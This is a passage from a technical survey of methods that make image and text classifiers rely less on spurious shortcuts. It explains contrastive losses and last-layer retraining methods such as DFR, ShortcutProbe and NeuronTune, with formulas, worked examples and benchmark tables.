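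This simpler correction sometimes works better than BiasCon. The table gives minority-group accuracy on two face-photo tasks. The hair colour task uses a subset of CelebA in which the two classes skew towards different genders, so its scores are not comparable with the usual CelebA results.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | BiasCon | Bias-balanced loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace: gender, with age as shortcut | 46.5% | 61.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
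| CelebA: hair colour, with gender as shortcut | 59.0% | 85.1% | 87.4% | 87.2% |

Barbano and colleagues object that BiasCon separates the negatives only from the positives with a different shortcut feature and ignores the rest of the anchor's class. Their own loss, ε-SupInfoNCE, treats the whole class as positives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\epsilon} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(s_i^+)}{\exp(s_i^+ - \epsilon) + \sum_j \exp(s_j^-)}$$

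Here s_i^+ is the anchor's similarity to positive i, and s_j^- is its similarity to negative j. The loss compares each positive only with the negatives, whereas Khosla and colleagues' loss also compares the positives with each other. The margin ε makes the loss pull each positive toward the anchor as strongly as if their similarity were ε lower. The pull therefore stays strong until the positive is clearly closer to the anchor than every negative.

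This loss doesn't use the shortcut labels, and by itself it scored only 33.2% on Biased-MNIST with 0.1% exceptions. It can be low when a waterbird on water is closer to every waterbird than to any landbird, but closest of all to the waterbirds on water. Barbano and colleagues therefore add a penalty called FairKL. It compares the anchor's distances to two sets of waterbirds, those on water, with mean μ and variance σ², and those on land, with mean μ′ and variance σ′². Treating both sets of distances as normally distributed, it penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

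$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{FairKL}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu')^2}{\sigma'^2} - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2} - 1\right]$$

If the distances to waterbirds on water average 0.2 and those to waterbirds on land average 0.8, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the FairKL penalty is 18. If the averages are equal but the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.65, whereas a method that compared only the averages would miss the difference. FairKL makes the two sets of distances similar but not necessarily small, so the contrastive loss is still needed to bring examples of the same class closer together.

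Adding the FairKL penalty raised accuracy from 33.2% to 90.5%. Combining the penalty with plain cross-entropy gave 79.9%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The full method was far more accurate than BiasCon in Barbano and colleagues' own test, but less accurate than BiasCon had been with colour jitter and extra sampling.

*SpurCon* adds another kind of label, the identity of the patient. In its chest X-rays, the diagnosis is a collapsed lung and the shortcut is a medical device such as a chest tube. Two scans of one patient, with and without the tube, may differ in little else. SpurCon therefore splits the positives into three sets:

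- P₁: same patient and diagnosis, different shortcut feature (weight α₁ = 4)
- P₂: same patient, diagnosis and shortcut feature (α₂ = 2)
- P₃: same diagnosis, different patient (α₃ = 1)

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SpurCon}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\alpha_k}{|P_k|} \sum_{p \in P_k} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

On Waterbirds, the bird's species takes the place of the patient. Suppose the anchor is a mallard on water, and its batch contains one mallard on land, three other mallards on water and 40 waterbirds of other species. Dividing each set's weight by its size gives the mallard on land a weight of 4, each mallard on water 0.67, and each of the other waterbirds 0.025. A gull on land therefore gets a weight of only 0.025, although it contradicts the shortcut just as much as the mallard on land.

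An experiment with artificial images confirmed the value of the first set, P₁. Worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with equal weights, 78.5% with a higher weight for P₁ alone, and 80.7% with descending weights. SpurCon's gain over simple reweighting, which used a logistic regression on the same pretrained features, was larger on Waterbirds (87.1% versus 79.4%) than on the chest X-rays (73.0% versus 71.0%). On Waterbirds, however, SpurCon also had the species labels, which contain more information about the bird than the class labels do.

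### When a biased model can replace the labels

Without labels, a model that relies on the shortcut can show which images have similar shortcut features. Hong and Yang's soft version of BiasCon, SoftCon, treats every image of the anchor's class as a positive but weights it by its distance from the anchor in the biased model's representation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SoftCon}} = -\frac{1}{C_i} \sum_{j:\, y_j = y_i} d(w_i, w_j) \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j / \tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / \tau)}$$

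Here w is the biased model's representation, z is the representation being trained, d is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and C_i is the sum of the weights. The imaginary dataset has 475 waterbirds on water and 25 on land. If the biased model puts the anchor at a distance of 0.05 from the other waterbirds on water and 0.9 from those on land, each waterbird on land has 18 times the weight of one on water. Together, the 25 on land have about half of the total weight.

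SoftCon requires only a biased model whose representation separates the backgrounds, so it does not use the split into correct and incorrect predictions. If the representation fails to separate them, the weights become nearly equal and the loss turns into ordinary supervised contrastive learning. SoftCon then loses its advantage but does not actively mislead the second model.

Hong and Yang obtained their biased models by limiting the features a network could detect. For Biased-MNIST, they used filters that cover one pixel at a time, which can detect a digit's colour but not its shape. Designing such a network requires knowing what kind of shortcut to expect. They suggest treating the features a model learns first as the shortcut instead, as in Learning from Failure, but leave this to future work.

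On Biased-MNIST with 0.1% exceptions, SoftCon scored 65.0% and Learning from Failure 15.3%. BiasCon, which uses shortcut labels, scored 94.5%, which suggests that the labels still help a lot in such an extreme case. However, some of BiasCon's lead over SoftCon may come from model selection, because Hong and Yang reported the epoch that did best on an unbiased validation set for BiasCon and the last epoch for SoftCon.

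Park, Chung and Choo (2024), in *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, use pairs of images for a different purpose, which is to find the part of the picture that contains the core feature. Their method does use the split:

1. Train several biased models briefly and collect the images that most of them misclassify.
2. While training the main biased model, remove images from this set if their loss falls below its early value. A falling loss suggests that the image contains the shortcut after all.
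3. Pair each training image with an image of the same class from the remaining set. A waterbird on water would ideally get a waterbird on land as its partner.
4. Find regions that look alike in the two images and that the second model uses more in the partner than in the original. Strengthen these regions in the original.

An image network first computes a grid of vectors, one for each region of the picture. For region n of the original, let m be the most similar region of the partner. Its weight is

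$$v_n = \max\left(c_n \left(\frac{2E'_m}{E'_m + E_n}\right)^{\kappa},\; 1\right)$$

where c_n is the similarity between the two regions, scaled so that it is at most 1. E_n and E′_m measure how much each region contributes to predicting the correct class, and κ is a setting. Suppose κ is 1 and a wing has a similarity of 0.9, with contributions of 0.2 in the original and 0.8 in the partner. Its weight is 1.44. The water might have a similarity of only 0.3 to anything in the partner, with contributions of 0.9 and 0.1. The formula inside the maximum gives 0.06, so the weight stays at 1. The method therefore strengthens the wing but never directly weakens the water.

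Its guidance loss combines two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = 0.1\, s \, \lVert \bar{z} - \bar{g} \rVert_1 + W\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(g)$$

Here g is the grid after weighting, and z̄ and ḡ are the averages of the original and weighted grids. The factor s is the rise in the partner's loss under the biased model, and W is the weight from Learning from Failure. The first term pulls an image's representation towards its own strengthened version, and no term pushes the representations of different images apart.

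On the BFFHQ faces, this raised accuracy on the exceptions from 75.1% with BiasEnsemble to 77.6% when 1% of the training examples were exceptions. The choice of partners mattered more than the guidance loss. Accuracy was 71.0% with random partners from the training set and 77.1% with partners from the filtered set. Removing the guidance loss from the complete method lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than the standard deviation. Park, Chung and Choo report the best accuracy each run reached on the test set, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

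Despite its name, the filtered "bias-negative" dataset contains many images that are not exceptions. On Waterbirds with 1% exceptions, filtering kept 80% of the exceptions and 2.75% of the other images. Since the other images were 99 times as common before filtering, they still make up about three quarters of the set. On BFFHQ, exceptions make up about half of the set.

### When the features come from a large pretrained model

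CLIP is a network OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Its representation can already contain the core feature, so adjusting how the last layer uses that representation may be enough. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) does this with Contrastive Feature Recalibration.

They first train CLIP's final projection layer in the ordinary way and collect the training images that the resulting model misclassifies. These images become the anchors, and only the projection layer continues to change. For each anchor, the method draws a random set P of correctly classified images from the same class. It adds the class centroid c, a moving average of the representations of such images. The loss is

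$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = -\frac{1}{|P|+1} \sum_{p \in P \cup \{c\}} \log \frac{\exp(z \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z \cdot z_p/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(z \cdot z_n/\tau)}$$

where n runs over images from other classes. A misclassified waterbird on land therefore moves towards correctly classified waterbirds, most of them on water. If CLIP classifies the waterbird on water correctly, that image is not an anchor in this loss, but it can be a positive for a misclassified waterbird. A second loss uses class labels alone to pull each class together across the whole training set, because the misclassified images are few and the network could overfit them.

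You et al. found that random negatives worked about as well as the negatives closest to the anchor. This may be because of how the method chooses its anchors. When the anchor is a waterbird on land, most random negatives already share its background, because about 95% of landbirds are also on land. Random negatives would be much less useful if the anchor were a waterbird on water.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets, for two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and the other with a vision transformer.

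| Method | CLIP with ResNet-50 | CLIP with vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45.6% (94.1%) | 57.9% (97.6%) |
| JTT | 61.7% (90.6%) | 83.6% (97.3%) |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 61.2% (87.1%) | 84.5% (97.5%) |
| Contrastive Feature Recalibration | 76.9% (77.6%) | 88.2% (96.8%) |
| Group DRO (uses group labels) | 75.1% (83.8%) | 90.8% (96.4%) |

The method is a better choice for the vision transformer, where it improved worst-group accuracy while barely lowering average accuracy. With the ResNet-50, its average accuracy was 9.5 points lower than Correct-N-Contrast's. Correct-N-Contrast's worst-group accuracy here is also far below the 88.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported with a differently pretrained ResNet-50, so the comparison applies to adapting CLIP and may not hold elsewhere.

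The recalibration loss accounts for only part of the gain. Without the second loss, which covers all the training images, worst-group accuracy fell to 69.7% with the ResNet-50 and 87.1% with the vision transformer. Both scores are still higher than those of JTT and Correct-N-Contrast.

### When the method uses no classifier's errors

In text, the topic can be a shortcut. In *SCISSOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) imagine a shopping site where all food reviews are positive. A classifier trained on these reviews may label a complaint about ice cream as positive, even if the training data never mention ice cream, because the representation of ice cream is close to those of other foods.

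Their method groups the training examples by the similarity of their pretrained representations and looks for clusters in which one label dominates. It then selects three partners for each anchor. The positive has the same label but belongs to another cluster, the intermediate example has the same label and cluster, and the negative has a different label. The method builds triplets from these four examples and applies the loss

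$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + 0.2\big)$$

where d is cosine distance. In each triplet, the loss pulls a and p together and pushes a and n apart until n is at least 0.2 further away. In three of the four triplets, n has a different label from the other two examples. In the fourth, n is the intermediate example, so the loss pushes the anchor away from a member of its own class.

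If the clusters matched the backgrounds in Waterbirds, this fourth triplet would pull our waterbird towards waterbirds on land and push it away from others on water. If anchors come equally often from two large clusters, and all representations have length 1, the average of d(a, p) − d(a, n) equals half the squared distance between the clusters' mean representations, which cannot be negative. The average loss on this triplet is therefore lowest when the two means coincide, as they would if the representation ignored the background, rather than when the network learns the shortcut in reverse.

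Yang and colleagues tested the method on Yelp reviews, training on the imbalanced clusters and testing on the balanced ones. The table gives accuracy for three pretrained language models. The third column shows the results with triplets chosen only by label.

| Language model | Without the method | Triplets by label | SCISSOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.2% | 88.6% | 90.7% |
| RoBERTa | 75.8% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
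| LLaMA 3.2 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |

Most of the gain came from the triplet loss itself. Choosing examples by cluster added 2 points for BERT and 0.1 for RoBERTa, and LLaMA had almost no room to improve. The test also uses the same clustering as the method, so it does not independently show that the clusters represent shortcuts. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such groupings more reliable by combining them across several representations.

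Other work on language models does use classification errors. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, evaluates JTT among other remedies.

The context-enriched loss of Deng and Yang (2025), in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, uses neither errors nor clusters. Each batch contains two randomly altered copies of every image, and the loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{n} \exp(z_i \cdot z_n/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_b = -\log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{i'}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

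The total is λL_a + (1 − λ)L_b. The first part pulls the anchor towards all images of its class, P, and away from images of other classes, n. The second pulls it towards its own other copy, i′, and away from everything else. (The paper prints a different formula for L_b, but the gradient it derives belongs to the version above.)

Without shortcut labels, this loss scored 74.0% on Biased-MNIST with 0.1% exceptions, compared with 65.6% for Deng and Yang's run of SoftCon. Much of its success may come from how the images are altered. The procedure applies colour jitter 80% of the time and turns 20% of images grey, so two copies of a digit often have different colours. Pulling their representations together directly discourages the network from using colour. Two copies of a waterbird on a lake would both still show the lake, so the loss would not discourage the network from using the background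 in the same way.

### One anchor under each loss

The table shows what each loss does with a waterbird on water, assuming that the models and clusters separate the backgrounds perfectly.

| Loss | Waterbirds on land | Other waterbirds on water | Landbirds | Source of information about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | Pull | Ignore | Push away those on water | First model's predictions or clusters |
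| BiasCon | Pull | Push away | Push away | Shortcut labels |
| ε-SupInfoNCE with FairKL | Pull and match distances | Pull and match distances | Push away | Shortcut labels or a biased model |
| SpurCon | Pull, most strongly within the species | Pull, more strongly within the species | Push away | A few shortcut labels |
| SoftCon | Pull strongly | Pull weakly | Push away | Distances in a biased model |
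| Park, Chung and Choo's guidance loss | Use to find the bird | Ignore | Ignore | Biased models' errors and losses |
| Contrastive Feature Recalibration | Pull towards the anchor if misclassified | Pull by class only | Push away by class only | CLIP's errors |
| SCISSOR | Pull closest | Keep between the other two | Push furthest | Clusters of representations |
| Context-enriched loss | Pull | Pull | Push away | None |

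Only Correct-N-Contrast, the guidance loss and Contrastive Feature Recalibration get their information from a model's mistakes. A model's predictions could replace the shortcut labels that some of the other losses need, but they can be a poor substitute. In the earlier estimates for JTT on Waterbirds, only about 26% of the misclassified waterbirds were on land. With these predictions in place of labels, BiasCon would treat many waterbirds on water as if their background differed from the anchor's, and FairKL would match the distances of two sets that both consist mostly of waterbirds on water.

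SpurCon's tests show that wrong shortcut labels can quickly remove its benefit. In photographs of skin lesions, where a ruler beside the lesion is the shortcut, its worst-group accuracy was 65.0% with the predicted shortcut labels. It fell to 60.8% when the researchers changed 10% of these labels in every group, and to 54.7% when they changed 20%. Simple reweighting with the unchanged labels scored 58.6%. These differences are uncertain because the smallest test group has only 27 images, so one image can change its accuracy by 3.7 points.

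## Correcting a trained model from its right and wrong predictions

Most of the similarity losses change the layers that compute the representation. But if an ordinary network already represents the bird well and its final layer gives the background too much weight, correcting only the final layer is enough, and much faster.

### Core features that the final layer neglects

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each network on the usual composite images and on images with a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

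| Training images with matching background | Usual test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The last network's training images included no birds on the wrong background, yet it recognised birds well when the background was removed. It had therefore learned to represent the bird, but its final layer gave more weight to the background when the two conflicted.

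All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have already taught them about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on pairs of pictures, with the shortcut (a 0 or a 1) on top and the core feature below. When the two always agreed in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. They then fitted a logistic regression to the networks' representations, using examples with balanced groups. This recovered the core feature well when the bottom picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. When the correlation in training was 95% or 99%, it recovered all three kinds of core feature almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

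Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), turns this test into a remedy:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and discard its final layer.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and an equal number from each other group.
3. Fit a new final layer to their representations by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
4. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random selections and average the weights.

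The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so each selection has only 532 images, each represented by 2,048 numbers. Without the penalty, the new layer could easily overfit. DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA, 74.7% on MultiNLI and 70.1% on CivilComments. Group DRO, which uses group labels for the whole training set, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9%.

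### Choosing the retraining examples without group labels

DFR still needs several hundred examples with group labels. Other methods choose or weight the retraining examples by how badly the trained network does on them. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), the method of Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, withholds part of the training set from the network and then retrains the final layer on that part. Example i has a weight proportional to

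$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i} \exp(-\gamma\, p_i)$$

where p_i is the trained network's probability for the correct class, and β_y is 1 divided by the number of withheld examples of class y. Setting γ = 0 balances the classes and nothing else. With γ = 4.4, an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.05 gets about 52 times the weight of one at 0.95. In the researchers' example with four groups, this setting gave the two minority groups 46% of the total weight, close to the ideal 50%.

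SELF, which LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar proposed in 2023, retrains a network's final layer on held-out examples where the finished network disagrees with a copy saved early in training. The early copy has learned the shortcut but few of the exceptions, so minority examples should be common among the disagreements. In the comparison that Zheng and colleagues compiled for NeuronTune, SELF has a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, compared with 90.4% and 82.0% for AFR. Both methods' models were tuned with group labels on the validation set.

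Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, object that AFR's weights ignore the size of the minority groups. If only 1% of examples are exceptions, a ratio of 52 to 1 still leaves about two thirds of the total weight with the majority. Their own method, loss-based feature reweighting (LFR), fixes the numbers instead. It withholds 20% of the training data and splits each class into correctly and incorrectly classified examples. It then takes the same number from each of the four sets, choosing the correct examples with the lowest loss and the incorrect ones with the highest. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite rule, but the abstract and the researchers' reasoning support this one.)

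They tested the method on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Matching backgrounds | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 48.7% | 30.3% |
| AFR | 86.7% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 84.7% |
| Equal sets, chosen at random | 75.5% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 67.5% | 78.8% | 82.1% |
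| LFR | 79.7% | 83.8% | 86.5% | 86.9% | 85.3% | 86.3% |
| DFR (uses group labels) | 91.6% | 87.3% | 88.4% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 83.3% |

At 95%, choosing by loss scored 19 points higher than choosing at random from the same four sets. A wrong answer is evidently a poor sign of a minority example, but a better one when the model is confident. At 70%, however, LFR did almost 5 points worse than ordinary training. When Ghaznavi and colleagues chose the misclassified images at random but still chose the correctly classified ones by loss, its accuracy rose to 84.7%. They suggest that when the shortcut is weak, many errors have other causes, so a high loss no longer identifies the minority.

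The last two columns show a less extreme test than they appear to, because the held-out data for those versions had 95% matching backgrounds. A higher percentage would have left too few minority images to select. These methods can correct a network trained on a perfect shortcut, but only with held-out data that include images where the shortcut fails.

### ShortcutProbe

Reweighting affects the shortcut only indirectly, by changing the mix of examples. ShortcutProbe (Zheng et al., 2025) first looks for the shortcut in the representation itself. It compares images that the classifier assigns to the same class, such as correctly classified waterbirds and landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, to find what they have in common.

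The method looks for a small subspace, meaning a few directions in the representation. Let A be a matrix whose K columns are those directions. The projection of a representation z onto the subspace is

$$s = P_A z, \qquad P_A = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

The projection of z onto the subspace is the point in the subspace closest to z. When the network assigns two examples of different classes to the same class, Zheng and colleagues call the examples' projections prediction shortcuts if the final layer, given only those projections, still assigns both examples to that class.

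The method learns A while the rest of the network stays fixed, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \operatorname{mean}\, \ell\big(h(P_A z), \hat{y}\big) + \eta\, \operatorname{mean}\, \lVert P_A z - z \rVert^2$$

Here h is the final layer, ŷ is the network's predicted class, and η is a setting. The first loss is low when the projections alone reproduce the predictions, including the wrong ones. The second loss keeps the projections close to the original representations. Without the second loss, the method could choose a direction that strongly affects the final layer but hardly occurs in real images.

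ShortcutProbe then fixes A and retrains the final layer to minimise

$$\lambda\, \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}} = \lambda\, \frac{\operatorname{mean}\, \ell(h(z), y)}{\operatorname{mean}\, \ell(h(P_A z), y)}$$

where y is the true class. The numerator falls as the final layer classifies the full representations better. The denominator rises as it does worse on the projections, so the ratio is meant to favour a classifier that works from the rest of the representation. The λ multiplies the whole ratio, so it mainly changes the size of the training steps.

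In practice, the method approximates the model's errors by sorting each class of held-out images by loss. It treats the half with higher loss as misclassified and the other half as correct, so neither set can be empty. From each half, it keeps only the images with the most confident predictions, such as the top 30% on Waterbirds and the top 10% on CelebA.

Zheng and colleagues compared the method with others that had no group labels, even for tuning. They gave DFR class labels instead of group labels, so it balanced the classes but not the groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

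| Dataset | Ordinary training | DFR (class labels only) | AFR | ShortcutProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.3% | 90.3% | 88.7% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 45.6% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
| CheXpert | 22.0% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| MultiNLI | 67.0% | 72.6% | 66.6% | 74.3% |
| CivilComments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 74.6% | 79.9% |

The Waterbirds result says little about finding shortcuts. Its validation set, half of which the methods used for retraining, splits each kind of bird almost evenly between land and water. Balancing the classes is therefore enough to balance the backgrounds too, and DFR came within half a point of ShortcutProbe. In CelebA's validation set, only 6% of blond people are men, so a method has to find the exceptions. ShortcutProbe's lead of 5.6 points over AFR on that dataset is much better evidence. (JTT, also without group labels, scored 40.6% there.)

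There is also direct evidence that the subspace contains the shortcut. The researchers found the images whose projections were most similar to each learned direction. On Waterbirds, one direction matched land backgrounds and the other matched water backgrounds. On CelebA, one matched men and the other matched women.

However, part of the gain in worst-group accuracy doesn't depend on finding the shortcut. In Zheng and colleagues' ablation on CheXpert, worst-group accuracy was lowest without the loss on the projections, but even a random subspace improved it.

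The ratio may explain some of this. Suppose the projections contain only the background, and half the images of each class in a batch are on water. Such batches are plausible because the algorithm draws equal numbers of supposedly correct and misclassified images. A final layer that ignores the background has a loss of 0.69 on the projections. One that is 95% confident in the class suggested by the background is right half the time and has an average loss of 1.52. The denominator therefore favours the final layer that relies on the background, and only the numerator counts against it. The results show that the method can work, but they don't show that it works by making the projections uninformative.

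### NeuronTune

Zheng and colleagues' other method, NeuronTune, compares images in the same row of the table instead, such as correctly and incorrectly classified waterbirds. It gives each number in the representation, or dimension, a score for each class:

$$\delta_i^y = \operatorname{median}_{\text{misclassified}} |z_i| - \operatorname{median}_{\text{correct}} |z_i|$$

Both medians are over held-out examples of class y. A positive score means that dimension i tends to be more active on the examples the network misclassifies. The method sets a dimension to zero for all images if its score is above 0 for any class. It then retrains the final layer on class-balanced batches and repeats both steps, keeping the version with the largest total of absolute scores.

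A toy example shows why the method needs the scores from every class. Suppose a representation's three dimensions encode the bird's shape, the amount of water, and noise. The final layer computes shape + 3 × water − 1.5 and predicts "waterbird" if the result is positive. The table gives the median values.

| Images | Shape | Water | Noise | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | −1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | −2.7 | Landbird |
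| Landbirds on water | −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Waterbird |
| Waterbirds on water | 1.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | Waterbird |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.9 | Landbird |

For waterbirds, the water dimension has a score of 0 − 1 = −1, so the method would keep it based on this class alone. For landbirds, its score is 1 − 0 = 1, so the method removes it. The shape dimension has a score of −0.6 in both classes, so the method keeps it. A final layer that uses only shape then classifies all four groups correctly.

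The method also removes the noise dimension, because its score for landbirds is 0.1. Removing it is harmless here, but the rule is strict. If a dimension's score in each class is positive or negative purely by chance, the method removes that dimension about three quarters of the time with two classes, and nearly always with nine.

The method can also remove core features. A ResNet's representation contains no negative numbers, so it might use one dimension for duck-like shapes and another for sparrow-like ones. If the misclassified landbirds look slightly more like ducks than the correctly classified ones do, the duck dimension gets a positive score for landbirds and the method removes it. This example suggests that a misleading dimension for one class can be a core feature of another, although Zheng and colleagues argue that this cannot happen in a well-defined task.

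#### What the theorem shows

The researchers analyse a linear model in which each dimension mixes a core part and a shortcut part. They first show that a dimension's score is approximately −2μ times its response to the shortcut, where μ is the average size of the core signal. This justifies the scores under the model's assumptions. They then compare the weights on the two parts before and after the correction. The weights depend on

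$$z^* = \frac{(2p - 1)\,\eta_c^2}{\eta_c^2 + \eta_s^2}$$

where p is the majority's share of the data, and η_c² and η_s² are the amounts of noise in the core and shortcut features. In their analysis, ordinary training gives the shortcut a weight of z* and the core feature 1 − z*. NeuronTune leaves the shortcut's weight unchanged and moves the core weight to about z*.

If p is 0.95 and the shortcut has almost no noise, z* is about 0.9. The core weight then rises from 0.1 to 0.9, close to its ideal value of 1, but the shortcut's weight stays at 0.9 instead of falling to 0. For a minority example whose core and shortcut parts have equal strength and point in opposite directions, the output moves from 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, a clear mistake, to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, a tie. So the theorem supports the claim that the corrected model is closer to an unbiased one, but not the claim that it has stopped using the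 shortcut.

It also assumes that each dimension responds about equally to the core feature and the shortcut. In that case, no choice of dimensions can separate the two. The toy case works because one dimension responds only to water.

#### Results

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The table gives worst-group accuracy for several versions of the method.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
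|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with balanced classes, remove nothing | 82.7% | 53.9% | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Choose dimensions on training data | 78.0% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 80.0% |
| Choose dimensions on validation data | 92.2% | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| Also retrain on validation data | 92.5% | 87.3% | 72.5% | 82.7% |

The first three versions all retrain the final layer on the original training data, so the difference between the first and third comes from removing dimensions. That difference is 29 points on CelebA but less than one on CivilComments, where balancing the classes already produces nearly all of the improvement, as it did for JTT. CivilComments scores are also hard to compare between papers because the groups can differ. Zheng and colleagues list four groups, based on whether a comment mentions any identity, while JTT's 69.3% is the lowest accuracy among 16 overlapping groups.

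Partial suppression did not help. On CelebA, multiplying the selected dimensions by 0.2 gave 71.5%, compared with 73.0% for leaving them unchanged and 87.3% for setting them to zero. The final layer can undo the reduction by making the corresponding weights five times as large, but it cannot recover dimensions that have been set to zero.

### Finding the shortcut in how examples cluster

*Let Samples Speak* also corrects the representation, but it uses the mistakes of a simpler classifier instead of the final layer's. Its method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), averages each class's representations to get a centroid, then assigns every example to the class with the nearest centroid. A waterbird that is closer to the landbird centroid is a likely minority example.

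A small model shows when this works. Let the core feature be +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and let the shortcut be +B for water and −B for land. If a share ρ of the images have the matching background, the waterbird centroid is at (2ρ − 1)B on the shortcut and 1 on the core feature. The landbird centroid is at the opposite point. A waterbird on land is closer to the landbird centroid when

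$$(2\rho - 1)\,B^2 > 1$$

When 95% of backgrounds match, B has to exceed about 1.05, so the shortcut need only be slightly stronger than the core feature. When 60% match, B has to exceed 2.2. Below the threshold, every example is nearest to its own class's centroid, and the method finds no minority to correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the method less useful for weak shortcuts.

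The method then averages the two parts of each class separately and takes the midpoint of the two averages. For waterbirds, the shortcut values +B and −B cancel, while the core value stays at 1. The midpoint estimates what the class average would be if the backgrounds were balanced. Next, the method learns one scaling factor and one offset for each dimension, shared by all classes, to bring every example close to its class's midpoint. A pure shortcut dimension has a target of 0 for both classes, so its best scaling factor is 0, while a pure core dimension keeps a factor of 1. The method then trains a new final layer on equal numbers of examples from the two parts.

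On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Scaling the dimensions without balancing the examples raised it to 87.9%, balancing without scaling raised it to 86.9%, and doing both raised it to 91.4%. When the researchers learned the scaling from random groups instead of groups split by centroid, accuracy was only 74.0%, so the split matters. The full method averaged 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments.

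Like NeuronTune, NSF treats each dimension separately, so neither can remove a shortcut that shares all its dimensions with the core feature. ShortcutProbe has an advantage here because its subspace can point in any direction.

### Why held-out data matters

All the methods in this section work best with examples that the network has not trained on. A fully trained network may classify all its training examples correctly, and its representations of those images can contain memorised details that a new final layer may use instead of the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues found that DFR did significantly better with held-out data than with reused training data. Zheng and colleagues report that, on Waterbirds, ShortcutProbe barely outperformed ordinary training when they built its comparison sets from training images.

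Waterbirds exaggerates the advantage of using validation data, because its validation set has balanced backgrounds and its training set does not. CelebA is a fairer test, since blond men make up just under 1% of both sets. NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was still 24.6 points higher when it chose the dimensions using validation data instead of training data.

But held-out data are limited, especially for the smallest groups. Half of CelebA's validation set contains only about 90 blond men. Withholding part of the training set, as AFR and LFR do, avoids using up the validation data but leaves the network fewer images to learn from.

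### When frozen features are not enough

A new final layer can use only the information in the representation. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests on paired pictures, it failed when the digit in one picture perfectly predicted whether the other showed a car or a truck. It also only partly reduced a network's preference for texture over shape. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its final layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

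A feature missing from the last layer may still exist in an earlier one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They select features from all the layers, train a new classifier on them, and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

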